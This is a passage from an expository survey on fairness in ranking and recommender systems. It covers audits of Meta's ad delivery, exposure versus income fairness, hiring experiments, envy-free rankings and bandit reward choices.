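| Sex | 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity | 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity | 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Guidehouse recalculated these figures from totals that Meta supplied and got exactly the same results, but it could not check the totals against Meta's internal records. Its tests on artificial data also showed that the results were sensitive to how certain Meta must be before it assigns a user to a race.

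Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, found three weaknesses in the agreement itself:

- It counts impressions. An advertisement that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has a variance of zero if the eligible shares are equal.
- It counts advertisements equally, whatever their size. Using data on about 33,000 political advertisements, the researchers calculated that leaving out the largest 19% would exempt 78.9% of all impressions from the 10% limit for race. This is what the rule allows, and is not evidence that Meta did it.
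- It allows *levelling down*, which means closing a gap by giving the better-off group less. Nothing in the targets stops the total number of impressions from falling.

They then ran 36 tests, each comparing the same advertisement with and without the system. The advertisements were for products such as hair care and golf, and labelling them as housing switched the system on. Each ran for a day on a budget of $20, with an audience balanced by race and sex. In all 18 tests of race, the variance by race was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it, and in 15 it fell below 5%. Differences by sex were already small without the system in most tests.

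The researchers could not see the eligible shares that Meta used, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the advertisements that ran under the system. Those advertisements therefore look close to the target almost automatically. The result still shows that the system shifted the audiences of very different advertisements towards a similar mix of people.

Along with this improvement, advertisements under the system reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and reaching a thousand people cost 12.02% more. In four of six paired tests of the hair-care advertisement, which Meta's algorithms would otherwise have shown mostly to Black users and women, the system reached fewer people in both of the groups compared. When the researchers instead split the advertisement's budget, they reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost. The loss therefore resulted from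 how Meta built its system and was not an unavoidable consequence of fairness.

The voluntary extension to jobs and credit seems weaker. When the researchers labelled the hair-care advertisement as housing, 43 to 44% of its impressions went to Black users. With a job or credit label, the share was 55 to 60%, close to the 60 to 65% it reached without the system. The test used only one advertisement, repeated on three audiences.

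Ebadolahi (2025) turns these findings into minimum standards in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, written for the advocacy group Upturn. A fair system should equalise the number of people reached, cover large campaigns as well as small ones, avoid levelling down and publish enough data for independent audits. Ebadolahi also points out that Meta's system covers only sex and race, so it does not protect people from discrimination by disability or national origin, or by a combination such as being a Black woman.

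Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. Unless the court extended it, the settlement no longer obliges Meta to meet the targets, although the Fair Housing Act still applies. Private groups already handle most housing discrimination complaints in the United States. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *2025 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2025) puts their share at 74.12%, compared with 4.85% for the federal housing department.

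In Europe the dispute has centred on jobs. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta discriminates by sex when it shows job advertisements, according to Berty Bannor, a lawyer at the Dutch women's rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann, who was interviewed for Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (October 2026). The case drew on research by the campaign group Global Witness, which ran real vacancies from the job site Indeed as Facebook ads with gender-neutral pictures and wording. Facebook still showed them selectively by sex.

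### When exposure is worth the same to everyone

If every provider gains the same amount from each unit of exposure, judging exposure and judging income lead to the same answer. Suppose each unit earns provider A an amount c(A) and provider B an amount c(B). Income is exposure times this rate, so income is proportional to merit when

c(A) × exposure of A / merit of A = c(B) × exposure of B / merit of B.

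If c(A) = c(B), the rate cancels, leaving the rule that exposure should be proportional to merit. The size of any unfairness also carries over to income, so a provider with 1.75 times as much exposure per unit of merit as another has 1.75 times as much income per unit of merit. The platform needs to know only that the two rates are equal.

The rate can vary from one list to the next, as long as every provider has the same average rate over all its exposure. The restaurants in the earlier example fail this test because the first appeared mostly at dinner time and the second mostly in mid-afternoon.

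When the gain is a click, exposure alone is enough to judge the rule from Diaz and colleagues if users behave as the position-based model assumes and everyone who makes the request is equally likely to want the item. Under these conditions, an item's expected clicks per unit of exposure equal its relevance. The rule compares only items of equal relevance, so equal exposure also means equal expected clicks. Exposure alone is not enough when exposure is proportional to relevance. An item with relevance 0.6 then gets 200 units of exposure for every 100 that go to an item with relevance 0.3, so it gets 120 expected clicks against 30, or four times the clicks for twice the relevance.

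When two singers' income depends on exposure in the same way, equal exposure gives them equal income, even with diminishing returns. But exposure in proportion to merit may not give income in proportion to merit. If singers earn the square root of their number of impressions in dollars, one who deserves and gets four times as much exposure as another earns only twice as much. Comparing groups by average exposure can also mislead, because the average ignores how exposure is divided within each group. Two singers with 10,000 impressions each earn $200 together, while a pair with the same average exposure, in which one has 20,000 impressions and the other none, earns about $141.

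The main objection is that platforms seldom check whether exposure turns into value at equal rates. Ursu's hotel data show that position did not change what a click was worth, but a click could still have been worth more to one hotel than to another. Rates may also differ between the groups that a fairness rule is meant to protect, since prejudiced employers will interview a smaller share of the women whose applications they view than of the men.

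### When the platform controls only exposure

A job site decides which applicants an employer sees, but the employer decides whom to hire. One could argue that the site should answer only for its own decision. Singh and Joachims call their merit rule the *disparate treatment* constraint, a name that reflects this division. They liken showing an item to giving a treatment, and a click or purchase to the treatment's effect. The rule tests whether the platform treated the groups alike.

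Without this limit, a travel site might have to give an overpriced hotel extra exposure to make up for its lost bookings. The limit also makes evidence easier to get. A job site may never learn who was hired, whereas Imana and colleagues could audit Meta using only the figures it gives to any advertiser.

But a platform controls who sees an item and when, as well as how much exposure it gets. The second restaurant got fewer orders because the platform showed it in mid-afternoon, so the platform can't blame the difference on the restaurant or its customers. The argument from control covers only differences in value that the platform's choices did not create.

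US discrimination law goes further than this argument would allow. As Ekstrand and colleagues explain, the *disparate impact* standard lets people challenge a practice that disproportionately harms a protected group without showing that anyone intended the harm. Showing the harm is only the first step in winning the case. The standard goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 Supreme Court case about a company that excluded many Black applicants by requiring a high school diploma for unskilled work. The company did not control who had finished school, but it had chosen the requirement. A platform that can foresee the unequal effects of its ranking rule is in a similar position.

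### When clicks carry users' prejudice

Relevance scores usually come from clicks, and people may click less on some groups for reasons unrelated to quality. Singh and Joachims note that the women's disadvantage of 0.03 in their example could come from 3% of employers being biased. This is roughly right, because if the best woman would have scored 0.80 and 3% of interested employers reject women, her score drops to about 0.78.

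A stronger bias shows how each rule responds. Suppose two applicants are equally qualified, and 40% of employers who look at either application would want it if they did not know the applicant's sex. A quarter of those employers will not consider a woman, so the man's measured relevance is 0.40 and the woman's is 0.30. The table divides 100 units of exposure between them:

| Rule | Exposure (man / woman) | Clicks (man / woman) |
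|---|---|---|
| Always sort by relevance | 61 / 39 | 24.5 / 11.6 |
| Exposure proportional to relevance | 57 / 43 | 22.9 / 12.9 |
| Equal exposure | 50 / 50 | 20 / 15 |

The first two rules treat the employers' prejudice as a fact about the applicants and increase its effect. The merit rule gives the man 78% more clicks, while equal exposure gives him 33% more, which is the effect of the prejudice alone.

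A similar loop can develop in advertising. In Meta's auctions, an ad's chance of appearing depends on the advertiser's bid multiplied by the predicted chance that the user will respond. If women have clicked less often on ads for warehouse jobs, the system predicts fewer clicks from women and shows them fewer of these ads, even if the advertiser wanted to reach everyone.

Biega and colleagues accept equal attention as the right rule when there is reason to suspect the ranking is biased and no reliable way to correct it. They also recommend it for lists that do not answer a query, such as the candidates on an election information site. According to the survey *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), equal exposure between groups rests on the assumption that measured scores do not reflect people's true effort.

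In *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking*, Balagopalan, Jacobs and Biega (2023) doubt that relevance can serve as a proxy for what a person deserves, even when there is no prejudice. Researchers developed relevance scores to help searchers, and they suspect that fairness researchers adopted the scores for convenience. An applicant who would be useful to an employer for six months may not be the one who would benefit most from the job, and a single score cannot represent both the employer's benefit and the applicant's.

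One study lists five conditions that a relevance score should meet and tests them in simulations where relevance is learned from clicks. The scores failed two of them. They were not available for all items, because only items near the top collect clicks, and they did not accurately show how much more relevant one item was than another. Sorting needs only the right order, but proportional exposure also needs the right ratios. If a model adds 0.2 to every score, two items scored 0.4 and 0.2 move to 0.6 and 0.4. Their order is the same, but the first item's fair share of exposure falls from 67% to 60%.

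Equal exposure does not undo the prejudice, however. In the table, the equally qualified woman still gets a quarter fewer clicks than the man. Equalising clicks would require a rule about outcomes, under which the platform gives her 57 of the 100 units of exposure. The case for equal exposure also depends on the suspicion of prejudice being correct. If her 0.30 click rate reflected a weaker application, equal exposure would waste employers' time, and the click log would look the same either way. An experiment that showed employers the same application under a man's name and a woman's name could distinguish prejudice from a weaker application.

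### How the examination function affects the result

All these rules need a number for the exposure at each rank, and the choice of numbers can change whether a ranking is judged fair. *What's in a Query* (2025) still assumes that attention depends only on rank, and gives the logarithmic curve as an example. Diaz and colleagues use two other models. In one, the user continues from each rank to the next with a fixed probability, called patience. The other adds the chance that a relevant item satisfies the user, who then stops reading, as in the cascade model.

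Suppose a job site places its three women first, fifth and sixth and its three men second, third and fourth. The average exposure of each group is:

| Examination function | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Patience of 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Patience of 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

The same list favours women under the first two functions and men under the third, because when employers read patiently, the women's first place is worth less and their two places at the bottom matter more.

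The formula for comparing exposure with merit also causes problems. In the doctoral thesis *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, Rampisela (2025) finds that researchers proposed many fairness measures without checking their limits. Some divide by zero in certain cases, as the merit rule does for an item with no relevance. For others, it is unclear which recommendations would get the best or worst score, so a score of 0.3 could be close to the best achievable score or far from it. Rampisela also finds no agreed standard for deciding whether a fairness measure is good.

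A platform can reduce the uncertainty by estimating its own examination probabilities from position swaps, and it can report how its fairness scores change under other plausible values. Meta's variance measure avoids choosing these probabilities by counting every impression as one, but this gives an advertisement that a user scrolled past the same weight as one the user read.

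## When does fair exposure still leave unfair outcomes?

A platform can measure examination perfectly, divide exposure exactly as its fairness rule requires, and still leave some providers far behind others. *Fair ranking* describes this as a gap between exposure, which researchers measure, and the provider's gain, which they care about. Its appendix gives several small examples in which providers receive equal exposure but unequal gains.

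In one example, two employers each see a list of three workers from a red group and a blue group:

| Place | Expected attention | Employer 1 sees | Employer 2 sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | a red worker | a blue worker |
| 2 | 0.3 | a blue worker | a red worker |
| 3 | 0.1 | a blue worker | a red worker |

Each group has 1 unit of exposure in total. But Employer 2, who is prejudiced against blue workers, skips the one in first place and reads the two red workers as if they were ranked first and second. Red workers then get 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.5 units of attention and blue workers get 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, while the platform still records an even split.

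Timing can have a similar effect. Suppose two news agencies publish equally good stories about the same event, and first and second place get 0.6 and 0.4 of readers' attention. The platform puts agency A first in the first hour and agency B first in the second, so each has an exposure of 1. By the second hour, interest in the event has halved. A's effective audience is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 and B's is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. To be fair to both agencies, the platform would have to alternate which one it puts first when news breaks.

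Other parts of the site can also make an even split of exposure uneven. Suppose a shop recommends five products equally often, but each product page also links to two similar products, and a fifth of visitors follow a link. In the survey's example, the two products linked from all four other pages end up with 24% of visitors each, and a product that no page links to gets 16%. Providers can also exploit a rule that gives every item equal exposure. If two sellers have two items each, a seller who uploads a copy of one item raises their share from 50% to 60%.

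### A hiring experiment

These examples use invented numbers, so they show that the gap is possible but not how large it is. Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, tested whether a fairer list changes who gets chosen. They recruited 1,079 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, to act as employers. Each person saw three lists of ten workers, one each for help with shopping, staffing an event and moving house, and ranked their top four from each list.

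The profiles came from TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for odd jobs. They showed the number of tasks a worker had completed, the share of positive reviews and a reliability score. Every list showed seven men and three women on one screen. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see the workers in TaskRabbit's own order, a random order or a fair order. The fair order came from Det-Greedy, an algorithm that other researchers had tested at LinkedIn. It fills the list from the top and keeps each group's share of the places filled so far close to a target. The target for women was 42%, their share of workers on TaskRabbit, and the algorithm put the three women second, fourth and sixth.

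Under the logarithmic curve, this raises the women's share of exposure from between 20% and 23% to 31%, about their share of the list. Their share of the choices also rose:

| Job | First choices, TaskRabbit's order | First choices, fair order | All four choices, TaskRabbit's order | All four choices, fair order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving house | 10.3% | 27.7% | 23.3% | 28.5% |
| Event staffing | 15.6% | 28.7% | 29.9% | 32.4% |
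| Shopping | 20.7% | 27.8% | 28.5% | 32.9% |

The fair order mainly led people to rank women higher among their preferences, and had much less effect on how many women they picked in total. At least half of the gain in women's share of first choices came from dropping TaskRabbit's order, because a random order alone raised that share to between 22% and 25%.

These averages combine very different results from the three sets of workers. In one set, the men had completed 306 tasks on average and the women 63. The fair order raised women's share of choices there from about 18% to 22%, averaged over the three jobs. In another set, nobody had done many tasks and the women had slightly better records. Women already received 46% of choices under TaskRabbit's order, and the fair order raised this only to 47%. The fair order helped women most in the third set, where men and women had similar profiles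 but TaskRabbit had put all three women at the bottom. Their share rose from about 18% to 24%.

The women had the same places in the fair order for all three sets, so they got the same exposure. But their share of first choices ranged from 8.5% to 60.7%, depending on the set and the job.

Some participants also saw the same lists with every worker's gender swapped, so that three men had the profiles of the three women. Any difference in how often people chose them must come from gender or from chance. Under the fair order, the three men got 30.9% of choices for moving house, compared with 28.5% for the three women. The women did better for event staffing (32.4% against 27.6%) and shopping (32.9% against 28.7%). Employers' ideas about who suits a job therefore affected the outcome even under the fair order. In a sample of 100 longer written answers, about 12% of people also said they had tried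 to balance men and women, and a few had favoured one gender for one job and made up for it in another.

The participants were choosing for an imaginary company, so nobody was actually hired. The researchers also selected lists with most of the women in the bottom half, where a fair order had room to help, so the gains may be smaller on ordinary lists. But real employers often have to scroll, which could make a high place matter more than it did in the study.

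### From recommended to contacted at Jobindex

Recruitment data from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, show how the gap between men and women changes after exposure. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 Jobindex vacancies from April 2023 to July 2025. For each vacancy, a recruiter searches a database of more than 180,000 CVs and usually contacts 15 to 25 people. Since 2023, a recommender has first offered the recruiter a list of 100 candidates, which the recruiter can use or skip. The site hides candidates' names, photos and gender.

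The researchers divided the chance that an available woman reaches a given stage by the same chance for an available man. A ratio of 1 means parity. For the 37,070 vacancies where the recruiter looked at the recommended list, the ratios for candidates on that list were:

| Stage | Ratio of women's chance to men's |
|---|---|
| On the recommended list | 0.66 |
| Viewed by the recruiter | 0.65 |
| Clicked for more detail | 0.74 |
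| Contacted about the job | 0.79 |

Here the gap narrowed after exposure, the opposite of what happened with the prejudiced employer. Judging the system by who was viewed would have overestimated women's disadvantage in who was contacted. When the recruiters went on to search the database, the ratio for the people they contacted was 0.88. For vacancies where they skipped the recommendations and only searched, it was 0.81.

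Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters choose more fairly when they examine candidates more closely. The records fit this, but there may be a simpler explanation. If the recommender listed some men with weaker CVs, recruiters choosing on merit would also have narrowed the gap. Recruiters also decided when to use the recommendations, partly by how hard the vacancy looked, so the comparison between used and skipped lists is not randomised. The overall level of the ratio is hard to interpret too, because it compares contacted candidates with everyone in the database, whatever their occupation. Recruiters contacted women at a higher rate than men in 13 of 87 occupational categories.

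Jobindex does not learn who is hired. About 15% of the people its recruiters contacted replied positively, 14% replied negatively and the rest did not reply, so being contacted often does not lead to a job.

### Two users, two items

Prejudice is not necessary for fair exposure to leave unfair outcomes. Saito and Joachims show this with two users and two items, where each user sees only one item:

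| | Item 1 | Item 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to user 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Relevance to user 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Merit (total relevance) | 1.3 | 0.7 |

There are two units of exposure, one for each user. Making exposure proportional to merit gives 1.3 units to item 1 and 0.7 to item 2. The split that does this with the most utility for users always shows item 1 to user 1. User 2 sees item 1 30% of the time and item 2 the other 70%. Item 2's impact (its expected clicks) is then 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28.

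If the platform chose at random, it would show item 2 to each user half the time, and the item's impact would be 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.35. The fairness rule was supposed to protect item 2 but leaves it worse off than random choice would, because the item's lower relevance reduces both its exposure and the clicks it gets from that exposure.

| Rule | Impact on item 1 | Impact on item 2 | Total |
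|---|---|---|---|
| Show each user the most relevant item | 1.30 | 0 | 1.30 |
| Exposure proportional to merit | 0.95 | 0.28 | 1.23 |
| Random choice | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Largest product of impacts | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.20 |

The last rule shows item 1 to user 1 and item 2 to user 2. Both items do better than under random choice, and users lose only 0.10 of the highest possible total. All of that loss falls on user 2, who was a little more likely to want item 1.

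Making clicks, instead of exposure, proportional to each item's merit would force the system to rank at random. For any one request, an item's expected clicks are its exposure times its relevance, so clicks are proportional to relevance only if every item gets the same exposure, however irrelevant it is. Singh and Joachims had considered a rule of this kind for groups of items.

### Envy-freeness and Nash social welfare

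Saito and Joachims instead borrow two tests from the economics of *fair division*, the study of how to split a limited resource among people who value its parts differently. Here the resource is the places on users' lists, which are split among the items.

*Envy-freeness* means that no item would gain by taking over another item's places. Under the merit rule, item 2 envies item 1. If item 2 had item 1's places (always for user 1, 30% of the time for user 2), its impact would be 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.42 instead of 0.28. When each user sees a different item, there is no envy, because swapping would lower item 2's impact from 0.4 to 0.3 and item 1's from 0.8 to 0.5.

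*Dominance over uniform ranking* means that every item does at least as well as it would if the platform ordered all lists at random, and at least one does better. The rationale is that a provider who does worse than under random order is harmed by the platform's choices and has a reason to leave.

The merit rule can fail both tests badly. Saito and Joachims construct markets with equal numbers of users and items, in which some items are popular with everyone and some users are more interested in every item. With 10 of each, the least popular item gets at most a third of the clicks that random order would give it. With 100 of each, it gets at most 4%. It would also get at least 50 times as many clicks if it were shown in the most popular item's places. These markets are extreme cases chosen to prove that the harm has no limit, so we can infer little from them about typical platforms.

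To find rankings that pass the tests, Saito and Joachims maximise the product of all the items' impacts, which economists call *Nash social welfare*. The product is zero if any item has no impact, even when the sum is large. In the example, the products are 0 for the ranking with the most clicks, 0.23 for random choice, 0.27 for the merit rule and 0.32 for showing each user a different item. A computer can maximise the product efficiently because this is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms, which has no false peaks where the search could get stuck.

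When only the top place counts, the result always passes both tests. It is also *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other ranking could help one item without hurting another. For longer lists, the proof guarantees only approximate versions of the two tests, and it requires every item to have several similar items that users want about equally. This condition is more plausible for songs on a large service than for a small job market.

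A platform can favour users more by raising each item's impact to the power *merit^α* before multiplying. With α = 0, this is the plain product. With α = 1, user 2 sees item 1 about a tenth of the time, the impacts are 0.85 and 0.36, and the total rises to 1.21. Both tests still hold. With α = 2, the total is 1.24, but item 2's impact falls to about 0.23, well below what random choice would give it. The platform therefore still has to decide how much merit should count, and any α other than 0 requires a merit function.

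Saito and Joachims tested the method on simulated markets of 100 users and 50 items, with five places per list. When popularity was as unequal as the simulation allowed, sorting by relevance cut the impact of 80% of items by more than a tenth compared with random order. The merit rule did this to 40% of items, and the product rule to none. The product rule reduced users' utility more in these markets, because it moved exposure away from the popular items that users tended to prefer. With α = 1, users' utility was at most about 4% lower than under the merit rule, and the average item's largest envy was more than 40% lower.

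The next experiments used two real datasets of labelled examples, treating each example as a user and each of 100 labels as an item. The product rule again produced almost no envy on longer lists. On one of the datasets, α = 1 gave users slightly more than the merit rule and spread impact more fairly compared with random order, but it caused more envy. These tests show how the mathematics behaves with realistic prediction errors, but not how providers respond, because no provider's livelihood depended on either dataset.

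Impact in these tests means clicks, which suits providers who gain only when someone wants the item. If a provider gains equally from every look, impact is the same as exposure, and envy-freeness means equal exposure. Tu and colleagues similarly note that their formula, which gives each provider its own values for a look and a sale, reduces to exposure fairness when every provider wants only to be seen.

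### Income fairness

Clicks can also be worth different amounts at different times. Li and colleagues therefore propose *income fairness*, under which each item's total income over many rankings should be proportional to its relevance:

income of A / relevance of A = income of B / relevance of B.

Income is again exposure times unit income. For each pair of items, the unfairness measure multiplies each item's income by the other's relevance and squares the difference between the two products. It then averages these squares over all pairs.

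Suppose restaurant A has relevance 0.8 and has earned 6 units of income, while restaurant B has relevance 0.4 and has earned 5. A is twice as relevant, so it should have twice B's income, but it has only a little more. The unfairness is (6 × 0.4 − 5 × 0.8)² = 2.56.

Their ranking algorithm, DIDRF (short for Dynamic-Income-Derivative-aware Ranking Fairness), reduces this number while keeping relevant items near the top. It builds each list in four steps:

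1. It calculates each item's *deficit*. The rate of income per unit of relevance that best fits the two restaurants is 8.5, so A should have earned 6.8 and B 3.4. A is 0.8 short, and B is 1.6 over.
2. For the next free place, it estimates how much placing each item there would reduce the unfairness. If the place would earn A 1 unit of income, the deficit alone suggests a reduction of 1.28. This overstates the effect, because the gap shrinks as A is paid. A correction subtracts 0.16, and the true reduction is 1.12. The estimate also allows for the income of items already placed higher on the same list.
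3. It adds this reduction to the item's value to the user, which is its relevance times the exposure of the place. A weight sets how much fairness counts, and a factor between 0.5 and 1.5 strengthens the fairness part when incomes are still far from fair.
4. It puts the item with the highest score in that place, updates the incomes as if the item had already earned the money, and moves on to the next place.

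The selection is *greedy*, meaning the algorithm fills one place at a time and never changes earlier choices. It can miss the best complete list, but comparing all possible lists would take too long.

The second step makes the timing of exposure matter. If a place in the ranking would give A only 0.1 units in mid-afternoon, putting A there would reduce the unfairness by just 0.13, so relevance mostly determines the order at that time. The algorithm makes up A's deficit mainly at dinner time, when exposure is worth more.

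Li and colleagues compared DIDRF with six other fair-ranking methods on two standard search datasets, the small MQ2008 and the large MSLR-WEB30K. Each test ran for 10,000 rankings of five places. In some tests, the system knew every item's relevance, and in others it had to learn relevance from simulated clicks. The table gives the unfairness that remained (the two datasets use different scales):

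| Test | DIDRF | Best other method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MQ2008, advertising incomes, relevance known | 1.21 | 1.34 | 10% |
| MQ2008, advertising incomes, relevance learned | 1.50 | 1.69 | 11% |
| MSLR-WEB30K, shop incomes, relevance known | 1.01 | 1.07 | 6% |
| MSLR-WEB30K, shop incomes, relevance learned | 1.35 | 1.46 | 8% |
| MQ2008, equal unit income, relevance known | 11.55 | 11.86 | 3% |
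| MSLR-WEB30K, equal unit income, relevance learned | 4.31 | 4.47 | 4% |

In the last two tests, every unit of exposure earned the same income, so income fairness was the same as exposure fairness. DIDRF still did better, but by a smaller margin. It also kept more relevant items near the top than the other fair methods. On MQ2008 with known relevance, its ranking quality was 176.6, against 175.5 for the next-best fair method and 200 for sorting by relevance. Compared with sorting by relevance, DIDRF lowered ranking quality by about 12% and unfairness from 24.18 to 1.21.

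The comparison shows that DIDRF is somewhat better than the other methods at making incomes fair. Li and colleagues had adapted all of those methods to aim for fair income too, so the comparison does not show how unequal incomes become when a platform equalises only exposure.

The algorithm also did not have to estimate what exposure was worth, because the researchers supplied the current unit income at every step, taken from the histories they had built from advertising and shopping logs. A real platform would have to estimate these values, and its errors would carry over directly into the deficits. If it overestimated what a restaurant earned at lunch, it would underestimate the restaurant's deficit and show it less often.

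The tests attached these histories to documents arbitrarily, so unit income had nothing to do with relevance, and this also hid a problem with the definition. A shop usually earns more per look from an item that more people want. Suppose two items each earn $10 per sale, and 60% of people who look at one buy it, against 30% for the other. Their unit incomes are $6 and $3, already proportional to their relevance. Income fairness then requires equal exposure, just as it did when clicks had to be proportional to relevance, and users see the less relevant item far more often than they would like. The rule works better when unit income varies for reasons that users do not care about, such as the time of day.

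### Wrong scores and prejudiced users

Defenders of exposure rules can reply that outcome rules need more information than platforms have. Equal exposure requires no relevance scores, while maximising the product of impacts requires one for every user-item pair.

Large errors in the relevance scores can do real damage. Suppose the platform in the two-user example wrongly believes that item 2's relevance is 0.6 for user 1 and 0.2 for user 2, when the true values are 0.3 and 0.4. The product rule would then show item 2 to user 1 about 81% of the time and never to user 2. Item 2's true impact would be 0.24, and the total would be 0.89, which is worse than choosing at random. But the merit rule uses the same scores, and with these errors it would leave item 2 with a true impact of 0.23. Large errors are therefore a reason to prefer equal exposure to both of the other rules, but they give little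 reason to prefer the merit rule to the product rule.

When Saito and Joachims added random errors to the scores in their simulations, users' utility fell slightly and the fairness of every method stayed about the same. Unlike prejudice, these errors tend to cancel out over many users, because they are as likely to favour an item as to harm it.

In *The Impact of Group Membership Bias on the Quality and Fairness*, Vardasbi, de Rijke and colleagues (2023) model prejudice as a factor that multiplies the relevance of one group's items. With a factor of 0.6, users who look at that group's items click on them 60% as often as the items' quality deserves. Under the merit rule, the prejudice counts twice, as it did with the two job applicants, so an equally good group gets 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, as many clicks as the other.

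If all users are equally prejudiced against an item, the plain product rule counts the prejudice only once. Multiplying all of one item's relevance scores by 0.6 multiplies the product of impacts by 0.6 for every possible ranking, so the same ranking still has the largest product. In the earlier example, where a quarter of employers would not consider a woman, the product rule would give the same result as equal exposure. This no longer holds when α is above 0, because merit then includes the prejudiced scores.

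The product rule does respond to prejudice when only some users are prejudiced. Suppose a red worker and a blue worker are equally qualified, and there are two employers, one who treats them alike and one who never chooses blue workers. Each employer's list has one place. If both workers got equal time with both employers, the blue worker would get half as many clicks as the red one. The product rule instead shows the blue worker only to the fair-minded employer and the red worker only to the prejudiced one, so both get the same number of clicks. But the prejudiced employer never has to consider a blue worker, and the fair-minded one never sees a red worker. Someone who thinks a job site should give every employer a mixed list would object, even though neither worker loses clicks.

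Vardasbi and colleagues propose to remove the prejudice from the scores before applying any rule. They assume that the true scores of the two groups have the same distribution, find the factor that makes the observed distributions match and divide the disfavoured group's scores by it. They pool many searches in which users are likely to be similarly prejudiced, because calculating the factor separately for each search would force the groups to be equal every time, even when one group is better for that search.

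The researchers tested the correction on scores from the 2009 entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology, after cutting one gender's scores to about 60% of their true values to imitate prejudice. Without the correction, that group's target exposure relative to the other was 60% of what it should have been. With the correction, the error shrank to about 10%. The method overestimated the prejudice, calculating that the scores had been cut to 55% of their true values instead of 60%, probably because the real scores of men and women differed somewhat and the method treats any such difference as prejudice.

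A platform can't check that assumption the way it checks position bias. It can move an album from first place to second and compare the clicks, but it can't change an applicant's gender. Sühr and colleagues could vary gender only because they controlled the profiles their participants chose from.

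## What should a bandit count as reward: being shown, being clicked or being valued?

Fairness rules for ranking usually start from existing estimates of relevance. A bandit has to estimate relevance while it allocates exposure, and its choices depend on what its designer counts as reward.

Papers on bandits use "reward" for two quantities. The *learning signal* is the response the algorithm records after each pull and tries to increase. The *arm's gain* is what the item or its provider gets. Suppose a service shows an album 600 times, 60 listeners play it and 5 become lasting fans. If the algorithm learns from plays, its signal totals 60. The singer's gain is 600 if she wants people to know her name, 60 if she lives on royalties and 5 if she needs an audience for a tour.

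| Reward | As the learning signal | As the arm's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure: each display counts 1 | Every choice earns the same, so the system has nothing to learn | Arms gain in proportion to their pulls |
| Engagement: each click or play counts 1 | The system favours the arm with the highest click rate | Arms gain only from users who respond |
| Value: a survey answer, a return visit, a skill learned | The system favours the arm that benefits users most, but it learns slowly because the evidence is rare or late | Arms gain from satisfied or lasting customers |

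Exposure is therefore useful only for deciding how to share pulls among arms, and most bandits learn from engagement instead. *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (2025), for example, describes a system that learns which mix of content types to show each user. Its reward is 1 if the user engages with the page and 0 otherwise.

### Two albums that are almost equal

Suppose 10% of visitors would play album A and 9.9% would play album B, and the page has room for one. Over a million visits, showing only A brings 100,000 plays on average, and an even split brings 99,500. The difference of 500 plays is the even split's regret, so an algorithm that minimises regret will eventually stop showing B.

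A classic result in bandit theory gives the number of times a good algorithm has to show the weaker arm. This number grows only with the logarithm of the number of visits. For these two albums, it is about 3.7 million in the first billion visits, so B gets about 0.4% of the displays even though it is 99% as good as A.

This takes a long time because the difference is hard to detect. A test would need about 1.4 million displays of each album to have an 80% chance of finding it. Until then, the split depends partly on luck, and B may lead for a while.

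A *contextual* bandit, which uses information about the user before it chooses, spreads exposure more widely if tastes differ, because it shows B to listeners who prefer B. It does not help an album that is everybody's close second choice. Guaranteeing such an album a share of the displays would require a rule separate from the click reward.

### Learning from the first click

*Cascading bandits* learn from ranked lists and assume that users follow the cascade model. The algorithm treats the clicked item as attractive and the items above it as unattractive, and it learns nothing about the items below. Its reward is 1 if the user clicked anything and 0 otherwise, so the expected reward is

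1 − (1 − relevance of item 1) × (1 − relevance of item 2) × …

The order of the items doesn't affect the share of users who click at least one. For the earlier albums of relevance 0.4 and 0.6, that share is 76% whichever album is on top, so the algorithm's reward is the same. But the weaker album gets 2.5 times as many clicks in first place as in second.

The most studied versions are *linear*. Each item has a short list of known features, such as its topics, and the algorithm learns how much each user cares about each feature. It scores each item by its estimated appeal plus a bonus for uncertainty, then lists the highest-scoring items. The bonus shrinks as data accumulate, so the algorithm eventually stops exploring.

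Mansoury, Pechenizkiy and colleagues (2021), in *Unbiased Cascade Bandits*, simulated three such algorithms on data from the film site MovieLens and the music site Last.fm. The algorithm that covered most of the catalogue showed 90% of the Last.fm items to at least one user, but the average user saw only 18% of them. On MovieLens the figures were 94% and 21%. Another algorithm, which used only topics as features, never showed more than 5% of either catalogue to anyone. A recommender should leave out what a person would dislike, so low coverage for one person is not necessarily a fault. Shrinking the uncertainty bonus of items already shown many times raised the first algorithm's coverage for the average user to 35% on both datasets, but helped the topic-based one very little.

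The stronger evidence of a fault is that a bandit can keep showing items that users skip. In *Exposure-Aware Recommendation using Contextual Bandits*, Mansoury, Mobasher and van Hoof (2022) simulated 50,000 lists of 20 items and found no relation between how often an item appeared and how often users skipped it. Some items that users mostly skipped appeared repeatedly, while some that users often clicked hardly appeared. Most items in a list of 20 with one click will be unclicked, but the pattern was the same when the researchers counted only the items that the simulated users had looked at.

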